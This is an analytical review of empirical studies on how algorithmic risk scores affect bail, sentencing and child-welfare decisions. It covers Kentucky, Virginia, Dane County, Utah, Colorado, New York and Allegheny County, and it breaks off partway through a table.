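*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the law's effect from other changes in 2011 by using high-risk defendants as a comparison group, since the law recommended nothing for them. The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions. The same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so Albright excluded those offenses.

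Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. Using difference-in-differences, Albright estimates that the law raised this share by 15 percentage points, or about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, while decisions for high-risk defendants hardly changed. The checklist had changed in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check for a pre-trend. That is a weak test of parallel trends, although the rise was large and came just when the law took effect.

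The 50% figure is for the whole policy. Some judges may not have heard risk levels before the law made them mandatory. If so, part of the rise came from the prediction. Albright used the cutoffs to estimate how large that part could be.

After June 2011, a defendant with 13 points came with a recommendation for lenient bail and a defendant with 14 points did not. Between those scores, the label also changed from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier jump in lenient bail from the later one, a design known as difference-in-discontinuities. The table shows each jump as the number of percentage points by which lenient bail was more common just below the cutoff.

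| Cutoff | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the moderate label compared with the high one, F the effect of the difference in felony records, and ω the share of cases in which judges heard the risk level before the law. Then at the moderate–high cutoff,

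after the law: R + L + F = 12.7

before the law: ωL + F = 6.5

and subtracting gives R + (1 − ω)L = 6.2.

We can estimate ω from the low–moderate cutoff. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation after the law and none before, so only the label should matter there. The jump at this cutoff was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already hearing the risk level in about 80% of cases (ω ≈ 0.8). If F is not negative, L can be at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 percentage points. R is therefore between 6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so the recommendation raised lenient bail near that score by roughly 30 to 40%.

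These bounds don't account for error in Albright's estimate of each jump. The earlier jumps come from less than three months of cases, and the difference of 2.0 points at the low–moderate cutoff is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true range is probably wider than 4.6 to 6.2.

Albright's other, more intuitive check covers defendants who faced only a misdemeanor charge and had a score of zero. Judges could tell that these defendants were low risk without hearing a label, so they probably learned little or nothing about them from the tool. Lenient bail for this group still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

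Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges felt they should defer to the legislature or didn't want to bother giving a reason for an override. The results are fairly strong evidence that the recommendation did not work only by giving judges new information.

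The recommendation also did not codify existing practice. The legislature took a prediction based on past cases and attached a much more lenient policy to it. That policy recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting it in 32%. To match the judges, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at about 4 points instead of 14.

### The same score, a different response

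Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports results by race. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores got lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it than Black defendants. The policy raised the rate of lenient bail by an estimated 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the gap appeared even between people with identical scores.

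Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share. Similarly, Stevenson had found that the change in racial disparities disappeared once the analysis allowed for different trends in different courts.

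This can happen even if no judge treats defendants differently because of race. Suppose two judges each give lenient bail to 30% of defendants. The first sees 1,000 white and 50 Black defendants, and the second sees 500 of each. A new recommendation leads the first judge to raise the rate to 50% for everyone, while the second ignores it. Across both courts, the rate rises from 30% for both groups to 43% for white defendants and 32% for Black defendants.

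It isn't clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from political criticism in more racially mixed places. But those places also tend to be more urban, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. Judges in cities may have ignored the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the race of their defendants, though the resulting gap would be just as large.

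The gap also opened while both groups were getting lenient bail more often. After the law, Black defendants with low scores gained about half as much, on average, as white defendants did.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in July 2002. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes in 1994, and to free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission built the score to identify the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders, using factors such as age, gender, employment and criminal record. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the judge received a cover sheet with a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

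In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that this produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the working paper for the same study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain how sentences could change without a detectable improvement in either outcome.

The study used state records of felony sentences from fiscal years 2000 to 2004. Defendants convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud were eligible for the nonviolent score if they had no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. About 65% of eligible defendants were Black.

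The recommendation affected sentencing for defendants near the cutoff. Those who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still used a lot of discretion, diverting fewer than half of the defendants who were recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of adopting the score by comparing eligible with ineligible defendants before and after 2002. The net effect on incarceration and sentence length for nonviolent offenders was close to zero, and the estimate was precise. Judges shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores, and these changes roughly canceled out. Perhaps judges treated an empty box as a warning, even though the commission had designed the score only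 to divert people.

The score therefore changed who went to prison but had little effect on how many people did. Neither the jump at the cutoff nor the average effect would have shown this alone.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a decline in reoffending, although in theory moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime. They measured reoffending as a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, so that any crimes prevented by imprisonment would count toward a decline. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

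One reason is that judges had other aims besides preventing crime. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they received higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the score, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, and their sentences became 12% longer. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that if judges had followed every recommendation, these relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. In the 2024 version of their paper, they report that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

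The score also predicted reoffending only weakly. Even a model the researchers built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, though it could still sort many defendants by risk. It's unclear how much of that sorting judges could do without help.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, but their data cannot exclude a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges seemed to respond most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient toward a white defendant with a high score than toward a Black defendant with the same score. The increase in these courts is less certain than the statewide result, because the researchers identified the courts by estimating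 a separate jump for each judge, which leaves few cases per estimate. A simulation suggests that racial disparities might have risen slightly if judges statewide had followed every recommendation, but that result is not robust either.

A separate score for sex offenders could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. Sentences just above the cutoffs were 34% longer than those just below. Yet after the state introduced the score in 2001, incarceration rates and average sentences for rape fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection to be lenient, much as Albright suggests for Kentucky. There were few such cases, and the explanation remains a guess, but the result is a reason not to infer a tool's effect from its design.

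### Why a score cutoff is usually cleaner than a map line

HOLC's staff fitted their lines to the neighborhoods, but Kentucky's cutoff of 14 points applied to every defendant in the state. A pretrial officer couldn't move the cutoff for a defendant who seemed likely to reoffend. So the forecasting objection, which seriously weakens the boundary studies, mostly doesn't apply here.

The short gap between score and decision also makes a risk score's effect easier to isolate. A judge in Kentucky set bail a few minutes after hearing the risk level, whereas the maps' estimated effects took decades to peak. Residents could also respond to the grades by moving across a map line, but a defendant cannot move to the other side of a cutoff between the score and the bail decision.

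In Kentucky, researchers could also reconstruct the point scores, which judges never heard. A judge who hears "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for another doesn't know that they are one point apart, so the label can lead the judge to treat two people with nearly the same record very differently. Albright cites a study by Bo Cowgill that made this kind of comparison in Broward County, Florida, and found that a change of risk label at a cutoff affected criminal proceedings. Kentucky's figures suggest the same thing, since the rate of lenient bail jumped by 7.9 percentage points at the low–moderate cutoff before the law, when no recommendation existed.

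But a cutoff's usefulness depends on how staff apply it. In Virginia, a probation officer or a prosecutor filled in the worksheets, and the results were available during plea negotiations, so a prosecutor who wanted a prison sentence had a reason to raise a borderline score past the cutoff. An unusual number of defendants just on one side of a cutoff is a sign of such manipulation. Virginia's judges could also find the exact score by looking through the worksheets, and a judge who knows that a defendant missed the cutoff by one point may disregard the cutoff.

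Regression discontinuity is also harder to use when a score has few possible values. Kentucky's score ran from 0 to 24 in whole points, so researchers have to extrapolate across the gap between 13 and 14. A one-point difference can reflect something that judges care about in its own right, such as a felony conviction. Felony records jumped at Kentucky's cutoff, which would have invalidated a simple regression discontinuity. Albright could correct for the jump only because it also existed before the law.

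Moving the cutoff can help show whether the recommendation affects judges' decisions, because its effect should move to the new cutoff, while a difference between the defendants should stay at the old one. Virginia raised its nonviolent cutoff by three points in 2004, but Stevenson and Doleac found that the change affected too few people to study.

### Uptake and the size of the harm

A simple calculation shows how much uptake matters. For each group, the change in lenient bail is roughly

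share of the group that gets the recommendation × increase in lenient bail among those who get it.

The first term depends on the tool and its cutoff, and the second is uptake. A biased score has no effect on decisions if judges ignore it. But if uptake differs between groups, a gap in decisions can appear even when the tool gives both groups the same recommendations.

In Kentucky, about 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but the share was 3.3 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white ones because more of them had high scores. If uptake had been 15 points for everyone, this difference would have widened the gap in lenient bail by about half a point (0.033 × 15). The difference in uptake, 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, widened the gap by around 7 points, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

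The tool's recommendation and the judges' responses to it both contributed to the harm. Judges had treated the two groups about equally at these scores before the law, so without the recommendation there would probably have been no such gap. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap across all defendants would have been only the 3.3 points that came from the scores, compared with the 9.3 points that Albright observed. Either the legislature or the judges could therefore have prevented most of it.

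Whether to blame the judge or the risk score depends partly on the baseline. A judge who ignored the recommendation and carried on as before did not make defendants worse off than they were in 2010. But that judge left many low-risk people facing money bail that they would have avoided if the judge had followed the recommendation. In Virginia, by contrast, judges used their discretion to spare young defendants most of the extra prison time that following the score would have added.

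Pretrial officers also affect whether risk scores are used. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that personal, professional and organizational pressures lead these officers to override a tool's recommendations. Judges may also worry about their own standing, since relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant can discredit them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect the way criminal court judges use pretrial scores.

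A program's effects can be much larger when it leaves officials less room to disagree. In a separate study, Albright (2025) evaluated an Administrative Release program for people arrested for low-level offenses. The program raised the share released without money bail or a similar financial condition by 50 percentage points, more than tripling the earlier rate. The rise under House Bill 463 was 15 points, but that law covered different defendants, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of discretion. The comparison does suggest that a tool that has had little effect as advice could have a large one, good or bad, if a legislature made it binding.

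## What have randomized trials of deployed tools found?

In Kentucky, Albright had to use high-risk defendants as a stand-in for what would have happened without the recommendation. If a court instead randomly withholds a score in half of its cases, existing practice continues in those cases, in the same months and under the same laws, so researchers can observe the baseline directly. That practice may well be unfair, but the unfairness affects both halves, so researchers won't mistake it for an effect of the score.

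### Dane County, Wisconsin

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. In Dane County, the choice was mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go home on a signed promise to return.

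From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff there calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analyzed the first year of cases, with 12 months of follow-up. To their knowledge, this was the first real-world trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions.

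The table uses their counts for 1,891 people, taking only each person's first case. The agreement figures come from a later analysis of slightly updated data by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Outcome | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
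| Defendant missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each half. But decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge had the score, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. As in Virginia, the score seems to have changed who got the harsher decision but not how many people did.

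The final results cover the full 30 months of cases, with two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report modest shifts toward the recommendations. For example, among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 58% got a signature bond when the judge didn't have the score and 45% when the judge did. Bail of $500 or less replaced most of the lost signature bonds. New-arrest rates were almost the same, at 27% without the score and 28% with it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also showed no significant differences.

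Of every hundred people with a score of 5, about 13 had to find bail money because the judge saw the score. This harmed them, even if people with low scores gained as much, so Danser and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the tool "caused no harms" and "simply had no effect".

The researchers tentatively suggest two reasons why arrests and missed court dates did not change. The PSA barely separated riskier defendants from safer ones in Dane County, and they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If a score changes that decision in 10% of cases, and 5% of the people affected respond, the rate of new arrests can change by at most half a percentage point. A trial could therefore find no effect on arrests even if the score considerably changed how judges treated people.

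### Offenses that only detention would prevent

Counting new arrests can't show whether a score improved a judge's decisions, because a judge who responded to the score by jailing more people of every kind would probably reduce arrests too. To improve decisions, the score has to lead the judge to detain the right people, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

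Imai and colleagues sort defendants by whether they would offend if released and if detained. "Safe" defendants would not offend in either case, "preventable" ones would offend only if released, and "risky" ones would offend in either case. A helpful risk score should make the judge more lenient with safe defendants and stricter with preventable ones. Its proper effect on decisions about risky defendants is less clear, since detention would not prevent the offense.

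Researchers can estimate the size of each group, even though they can't tell which group a particular person belongs to. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charges and record, and the judge releases 60 and detains 40. If 30% of the released people offend and 20% of the detained people offend anyway, then about 20% of the 100 are risky (they would offend either way), 10% are preventable (they would offend only if released) and 70% are safe (they would not offend either way).

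This calculation assumes that the released and detained people were otherwise alike. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, and the researchers had no record of this information. They tested how much such information could change their results and found the results mostly stable, though less so for women. The calculation also assumes that a harsher decision never causes an offense. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that this could be false if the strain of raising bail money leads someone to commit a crime.

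For missed court dates, the study classifies 67% of defendants as safe, 20% as risky and 13% as preventable with some amount of bail. Showing the score had little overall effect on how the judge treated any of these groups.

The score may have affected men and women differently. In the interim counts, women got signature bonds in 79% of cases without the score and 84% with it, while the figure for men fell from 74% to 72%. With the score, the judge seemed more lenient toward women regardless of their risk, and stricter toward men at higher risk of violent crime. The score may therefore have widened an existing gap between the sexes, although sex is not one of its inputs. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the sample included only 400 women. They found no clear effect on the gap between white and non-white men.

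### Did the judge make fewer mistakes with the score?

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They counted two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then offends. The other is requiring bail from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, which can't be observed in any single case.

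The lottery gets around this problem. On average, both halves contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one half, then fewer of them must have wrongly received bail there. The change in the judge's overall error rate is therefore

(F<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>) − (F<sub>0</sub> − T<sub>0</sub>),

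where F is the share of all cases in which someone got a signature bond and offended, T is the share in which someone got one and did not, and the subscripts mean with the score (1) and without it (0). In the interim counts for new arrests, F was 22.4% without the score and 21.3% with it, while T was 52.4% and 53.1%. The error rate fell by slightly under 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way. With a more refined method, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

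No court let the score decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. For missed court dates and violent crime, the score alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge, mainly by recommending bail for people who would not have offended. The same was true of a large language model the researchers tried in place of the judge in 2024, though current models may do better.

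The comparison counts both kinds of mistake equally. Since only about 6% of defendants had a new arrest for violence, almost anyone who asks for cash bail more often will make more mistakes by this measure. The PSA recommended it in 36% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the result is good evidence that the recommendations were too strict, but it doesn't show that the score ranks defendants by risk less accurately than a judge does.

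### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, again using only each person's first arrest in the study. The trial randomly assigned defendants rather than cases, so if the judge was not shown a person's score after the first arrest, it would not be shown after a later arrest either. People with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read were left out.

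Judges in Utah made these decisions without a hearing. They read the charges, a police officer's sworn statement about the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up, and the PSA if the defendant was in the group assigned to receive it. The researchers obtained the same files, so they could account for everything the judge had seen, including the text of the officer's statement. This makes their method of sorting defendants more credible here than in Dane County.

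Judges released 23.6% of defendants on a promise to return, with no cash bail, when they saw the score, compared with 18.3% when they did not. This increase of more than a quarter is far too large to be due to chance in a trial of this size. The published figures imply that about 17% of defendants had a new arrest or citation within two years if the judge saw the score, compared with 16% if the judge did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 2 percentage points.

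The contrast with Dane County shows how much a tool's effect depends on existing practice. In both places, the PSA recommended release without cash bail in roughly 65% of cases. Dane County's judge was already granting such release in 75% of cases, so the tool was stricter than the judge. In Utah, judges were granting it in fewer than one case in five, so the same tool pushed them toward leniency.

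Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores in general. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does nothing, but a judge needs to know how much bail would change that. Some high-risk people will offend either way, and bail may make others more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that account for the outcomes under each decision, although they have not yet built one for courts to use.

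### Child protection in Colorado

In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate around 30%. Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built a tool for these teams that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years. They trained it on about 500,000 earlier records, and most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with the agency. Because the tool predicts what the agency will do rather than how much danger a child is in, it codifies past practice quite directly.

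*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested the scoring tool on 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Households were randomly assigned to one of two groups and stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The team could see scores for one group, while the same screen showed none for the other. Workers didn't have to look at the scores, but their notes record them in at least 73% of the decisions where they were available.

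Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, because the agency's own records would show more abuse wherever the agency looked for it. They combined six kinds of visit that research has linked to maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into a single harm index.

Giving teams access to the scores lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13.

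These results are promising but only just statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a change in the index this large about 4.6% of the time, and none of its six components meets the usual 5% threshold on its own. The researchers chose the components before the trial, but not the method for combining them. Most of the other methods they tried give similar results. The weakest result comes from a simple count of relevant visits, where chance alone would produce a change as large as the one observed 10% of the time.

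The findings on inequality are less certain. Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families than for other children. These gaps were 50 to 80% smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

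They argue that the estimates are still informative. If we assume that any change from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase is equally likely, the data mostly rule out a worsening of the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. But this assumption treats a complete reversal of a gap as just as likely as no change, and a more skeptical reader would be less sure. Even under this assumption, the data don't rule out a worsening for Black children, who made up only 4% of the sample.

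Black children were also more likely to face an investigation. Among children with below-median risk scores, the gap was 60 percentage points when teams had no access to the tool, and it largely disappeared when they had access. This result rests on very few children, since the sample included 170 Black children in all and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

Seeing the scores changed which children workers investigated, but workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and the total number of investigations hardly changed. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the scores. The agency investigated none of these children, so the teams with the tool were probably better at recognizing who was safe. In investigations, workers found an injury about 11% of the time with the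 tool and 6% without it.

The teams' notes suggest a reason. When workers had the scores, they wrote slightly more about who lived with the child and how the new report compared with the family's history. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing that history together, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The tool could not take that allegation into account. Its benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

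The trial is useful evidence that a tool trained on past decisions need not amplify them. But the teams in it treated the score as one piece of information among several, and the researchers' simulations suggest that deciding automatically from the score would have done worse. The trial therefore gives little reassurance about an agency that makes the score binding.

### What trials can miss

A finding of "no significant effect" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a serious harm. In the interim data from Dane County, 49 people had a new arrest for violence when the judge did not see the score, and 60 when the judge did. This difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 3. A rise of 3 points from the starting rate of 5.2% would be an increase of more than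 half. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes the final results more carefully than the researchers did, stating that the study "did not identify any harmful effects".

Effects on rare harms are the hardest to detect. In the Colorado trial, doctors explicitly recorded maltreatment for only about 1% of the control group. The researchers calculated that the trial had roughly a 30% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed on that outcome.

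Trials also tend to end before slow effects can appear. A person who loses a job or a home because of a few weeks in jail may feel the consequences for decades, but researchers in Dane County and Utah followed defendants for two years at most. The control groups may not remain unexposed to the tool for much longer than that. In a memo announcing the end of randomization, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) told Dane County officials that from January 2020, four years before the final results, staff would print the PSA score for all eligible defendants in custody. If police arrested someone from the original control group again after that date, the judge could see the score.

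Another difficulty is that judges who see a score in half of their cases may treat it differently than if they saw it every time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people like to be consistent, so a judge might ignore an aid that is often missing. In the simplest version of their model, a judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than some fraction of cases. If that fraction is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of cases would find no effect, but a county that then used the score in every case could see a large one.

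Raji and Liu describe two other ways a trial's design could affect the result. Judges may stop responding to the tool if it flags too many people as high risk, or if they notice it making mistakes. Raji and Liu use the Dane County data to simulate how such behavior would change the estimates. The simulations show that the problem could matter, but not that the judge there behaved this way.

Judges may also learn to guess the missing scores, which would hide part of the tool's effect. Imai and colleagues assume that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in another, and they defend this partly by leaving out repeat arrests. That prevents a defendant's first case from influencing the decision in their second, but judges can still learn from other defendants' cases.

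In Colorado, Grimon and Mills checked whether the tool had drawn resources away from families in the control group. Children in that group did not do noticeably worse on days when the team could see scores for more of the other families, though the estimates are imprecise. The benefits were also stable over the first three quarters of the trial, which is some evidence against the idea that workers gradually learned from the tool and applied the lessons to every family.

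One remedy is to vary how often each judge sees the score, for example by showing it to some judges in a quarter of cases and to others in three quarters. This design can reveal whether the score's effect in a single case depends on how often the judge sees it. But it requires many judges, and according to Raji and Liu, the Dane County data they used included only one.

Even that design would miss changes that affect a whole court system. If every judge in a state used the PSA, prosecutors might charge differently to influence the score, or legislators might rewrite the bail laws around it. These changes would reach defendants in both halves of a trial, so comparing the halves would not detect them. Dane County made a similar change on a smaller scale early in the research, when it moved first court appearances so that defendants would see a court official sooner. Any good or harm this did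 was the same with and without the score, so the trial could not measure it.

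## How unequal were decisions before the tool arrived?

A randomized trial provides its own baseline, but most agencies adopt a tool for every case at once. Researchers must then reconstruct earlier practice from old records, as economists did when they used county mortgage books to find where the Federal Housing Administration was insuring loans before the Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew its maps. A raw gap in past decisions doesn't show what caused it. If judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants, the gap could have come from the judges, from differences between the defendants, or from both, and each cause would affect a new tool differently.

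### Bail in New York City

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among defendants who came before the same court at around the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

Bail judges are supposed to release most people while limiting misconduct, which here means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They call any remaining racial difference in release rates the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. It can result from prejudice and false beliefs, but also from the use of race-neutral facts that put Black defendants at a disadvantage, so a judge can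 cause it without intending to.

Comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal records reduces the gap to 5.2 points, but judges may have known things about the defendants that the researchers did not. Adjusting for criminal records can also hide discrimination. If police stop Black people more often, Black defendants will have longer records than white defendants who behaved the same way, and a judge who relies on those records will detain more Black defendants. Comparing only people with equal records removes that part of the gap from the estimate.

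Matching people on misconduct potential avoids both problems, but as in Dane County, nobody knows how the detained people would have behaved. Arnold and colleagues show that they need only the average misconduct risk for each race, which they estimate using the way the city assigns judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so within a given court and period each one sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for defendants in general. No judge was that lenient, but some came fairly close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released.

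The table combines these estimates with the citywide figures, per 1,000 defendants of each race.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble if released | 654 | 564 |
| Number of these whom judges released | 563 (86%) | 464 (82%) |
| Would miss court or have a new arrest if released | 346 | 436 |
| Number of these whom judges released | 204 (59%) | 231 (53%) |

White defendants had the advantage in both groups. Let Δ<sub>0</sub> be the gap in release rates among people who would stay out of trouble, Δ<sub>1</sub> the gap among those who would not, and μ the share of all defendants who would not, about 39%. The disparate impact is

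(1 − μ)Δ<sub>0</sub> + μΔ<sub>1</sub> = 0.61 × 3.8 + 0.39 × 6.0 ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

This rough calculation ignores differences between courts and periods. Arnold and colleagues account for them and estimate a disparate impact of 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap. The other 2.6 points reflect the higher estimated risk of Black defendants. Two simpler ways of extending the curve give a disparate impact of 5.4 points, or 79%.

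The method assumes that judges are assigned effectively at random, and that they affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. Both assumptions seem reasonable here. The extension of the curve is less certain, because it concerns people whom even lenient judges detained, but it would have to be badly wrong to erase the result. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the disparate impact would be zero only if the risk for Black defendants were 51.6%. By the figures in the table, about 93% of the detained Black defendants would then have committed misconduct if released, compared with 61% of the detained white defendants. That is hard to believe, although a smaller error could still bring the share well below two-thirds.

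The remaining third of the gap may also partly reflect discrimination. A new arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, some of the difference in measured risk comes from policing. Arnold and colleagues hold such factors fixed, so their estimate covers only the disparity that judges added.

A model trained to copy these judges would probably reproduce much of the 4.2-point gap between equally risky defendants, and an auditor could blame the model for a disparity that already existed. But the judges typically already received a release recommendation from a local nonprofit, based on a six-item checklist, and the study doesn't separate its influence from the judges' own views. The 4.2-point gap is therefore a good baseline for a court that wants to replace such a checklist, but a less reliable one for a court that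 has never used a score.

The baseline also depends on which judges are serving. Disparate impact was lower among newly appointed judges, more lenient judges and judges with a larger share of Black defendants. If a court adopted a score just as several long-serving judges retired, the gap might well narrow even if the score had no effect.

### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of child abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family for an investigation. Before the tool, staff could look up a family's history in linked county records but had little guidance on how to use that history. The tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

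*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version of the tool. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again, and another predicted whether the child would go into foster care. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the system labeled the report a "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor could still approve turning it away.

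The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but which reports it investigated changed. Among reports that scored in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff still used their own judgment. When a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to investigate reports wrongly labeled "mandatory" than those labeled correctly.

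*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares decisions by workers who had the tool's score with a hypothetical in which the county investigated every child with a high score and no others. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points for the workers and 20 in the hypothetical. Following the score alone would therefore have produced more unequal decisions than the workers made. Neither figure describes decisions from before the tool, so the comparison doesn't show whether adopting it made decisions more or less equal.

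The hypothetical policy would also have led to more investigations than the workers' decisions did, so part of the difference may come from where the researchers set the cutoff. A stricter cutoff narrows the gap, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. In updated data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores in the mandatory range, a gap of 11.7 points, compared with 7.1 points in the workers' decisions.

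### Two versions of the same past

The county contacted the researchers in April 2022, which led to the updated data. The county's analysts used different files, which had more reliable identification numbers for children and a different way of marking families who already had an open case. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation with the new files in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the share of children screened in, among reports where staff had a choice.

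| Data | Black, before | White, before | Gap | Black, after | White, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
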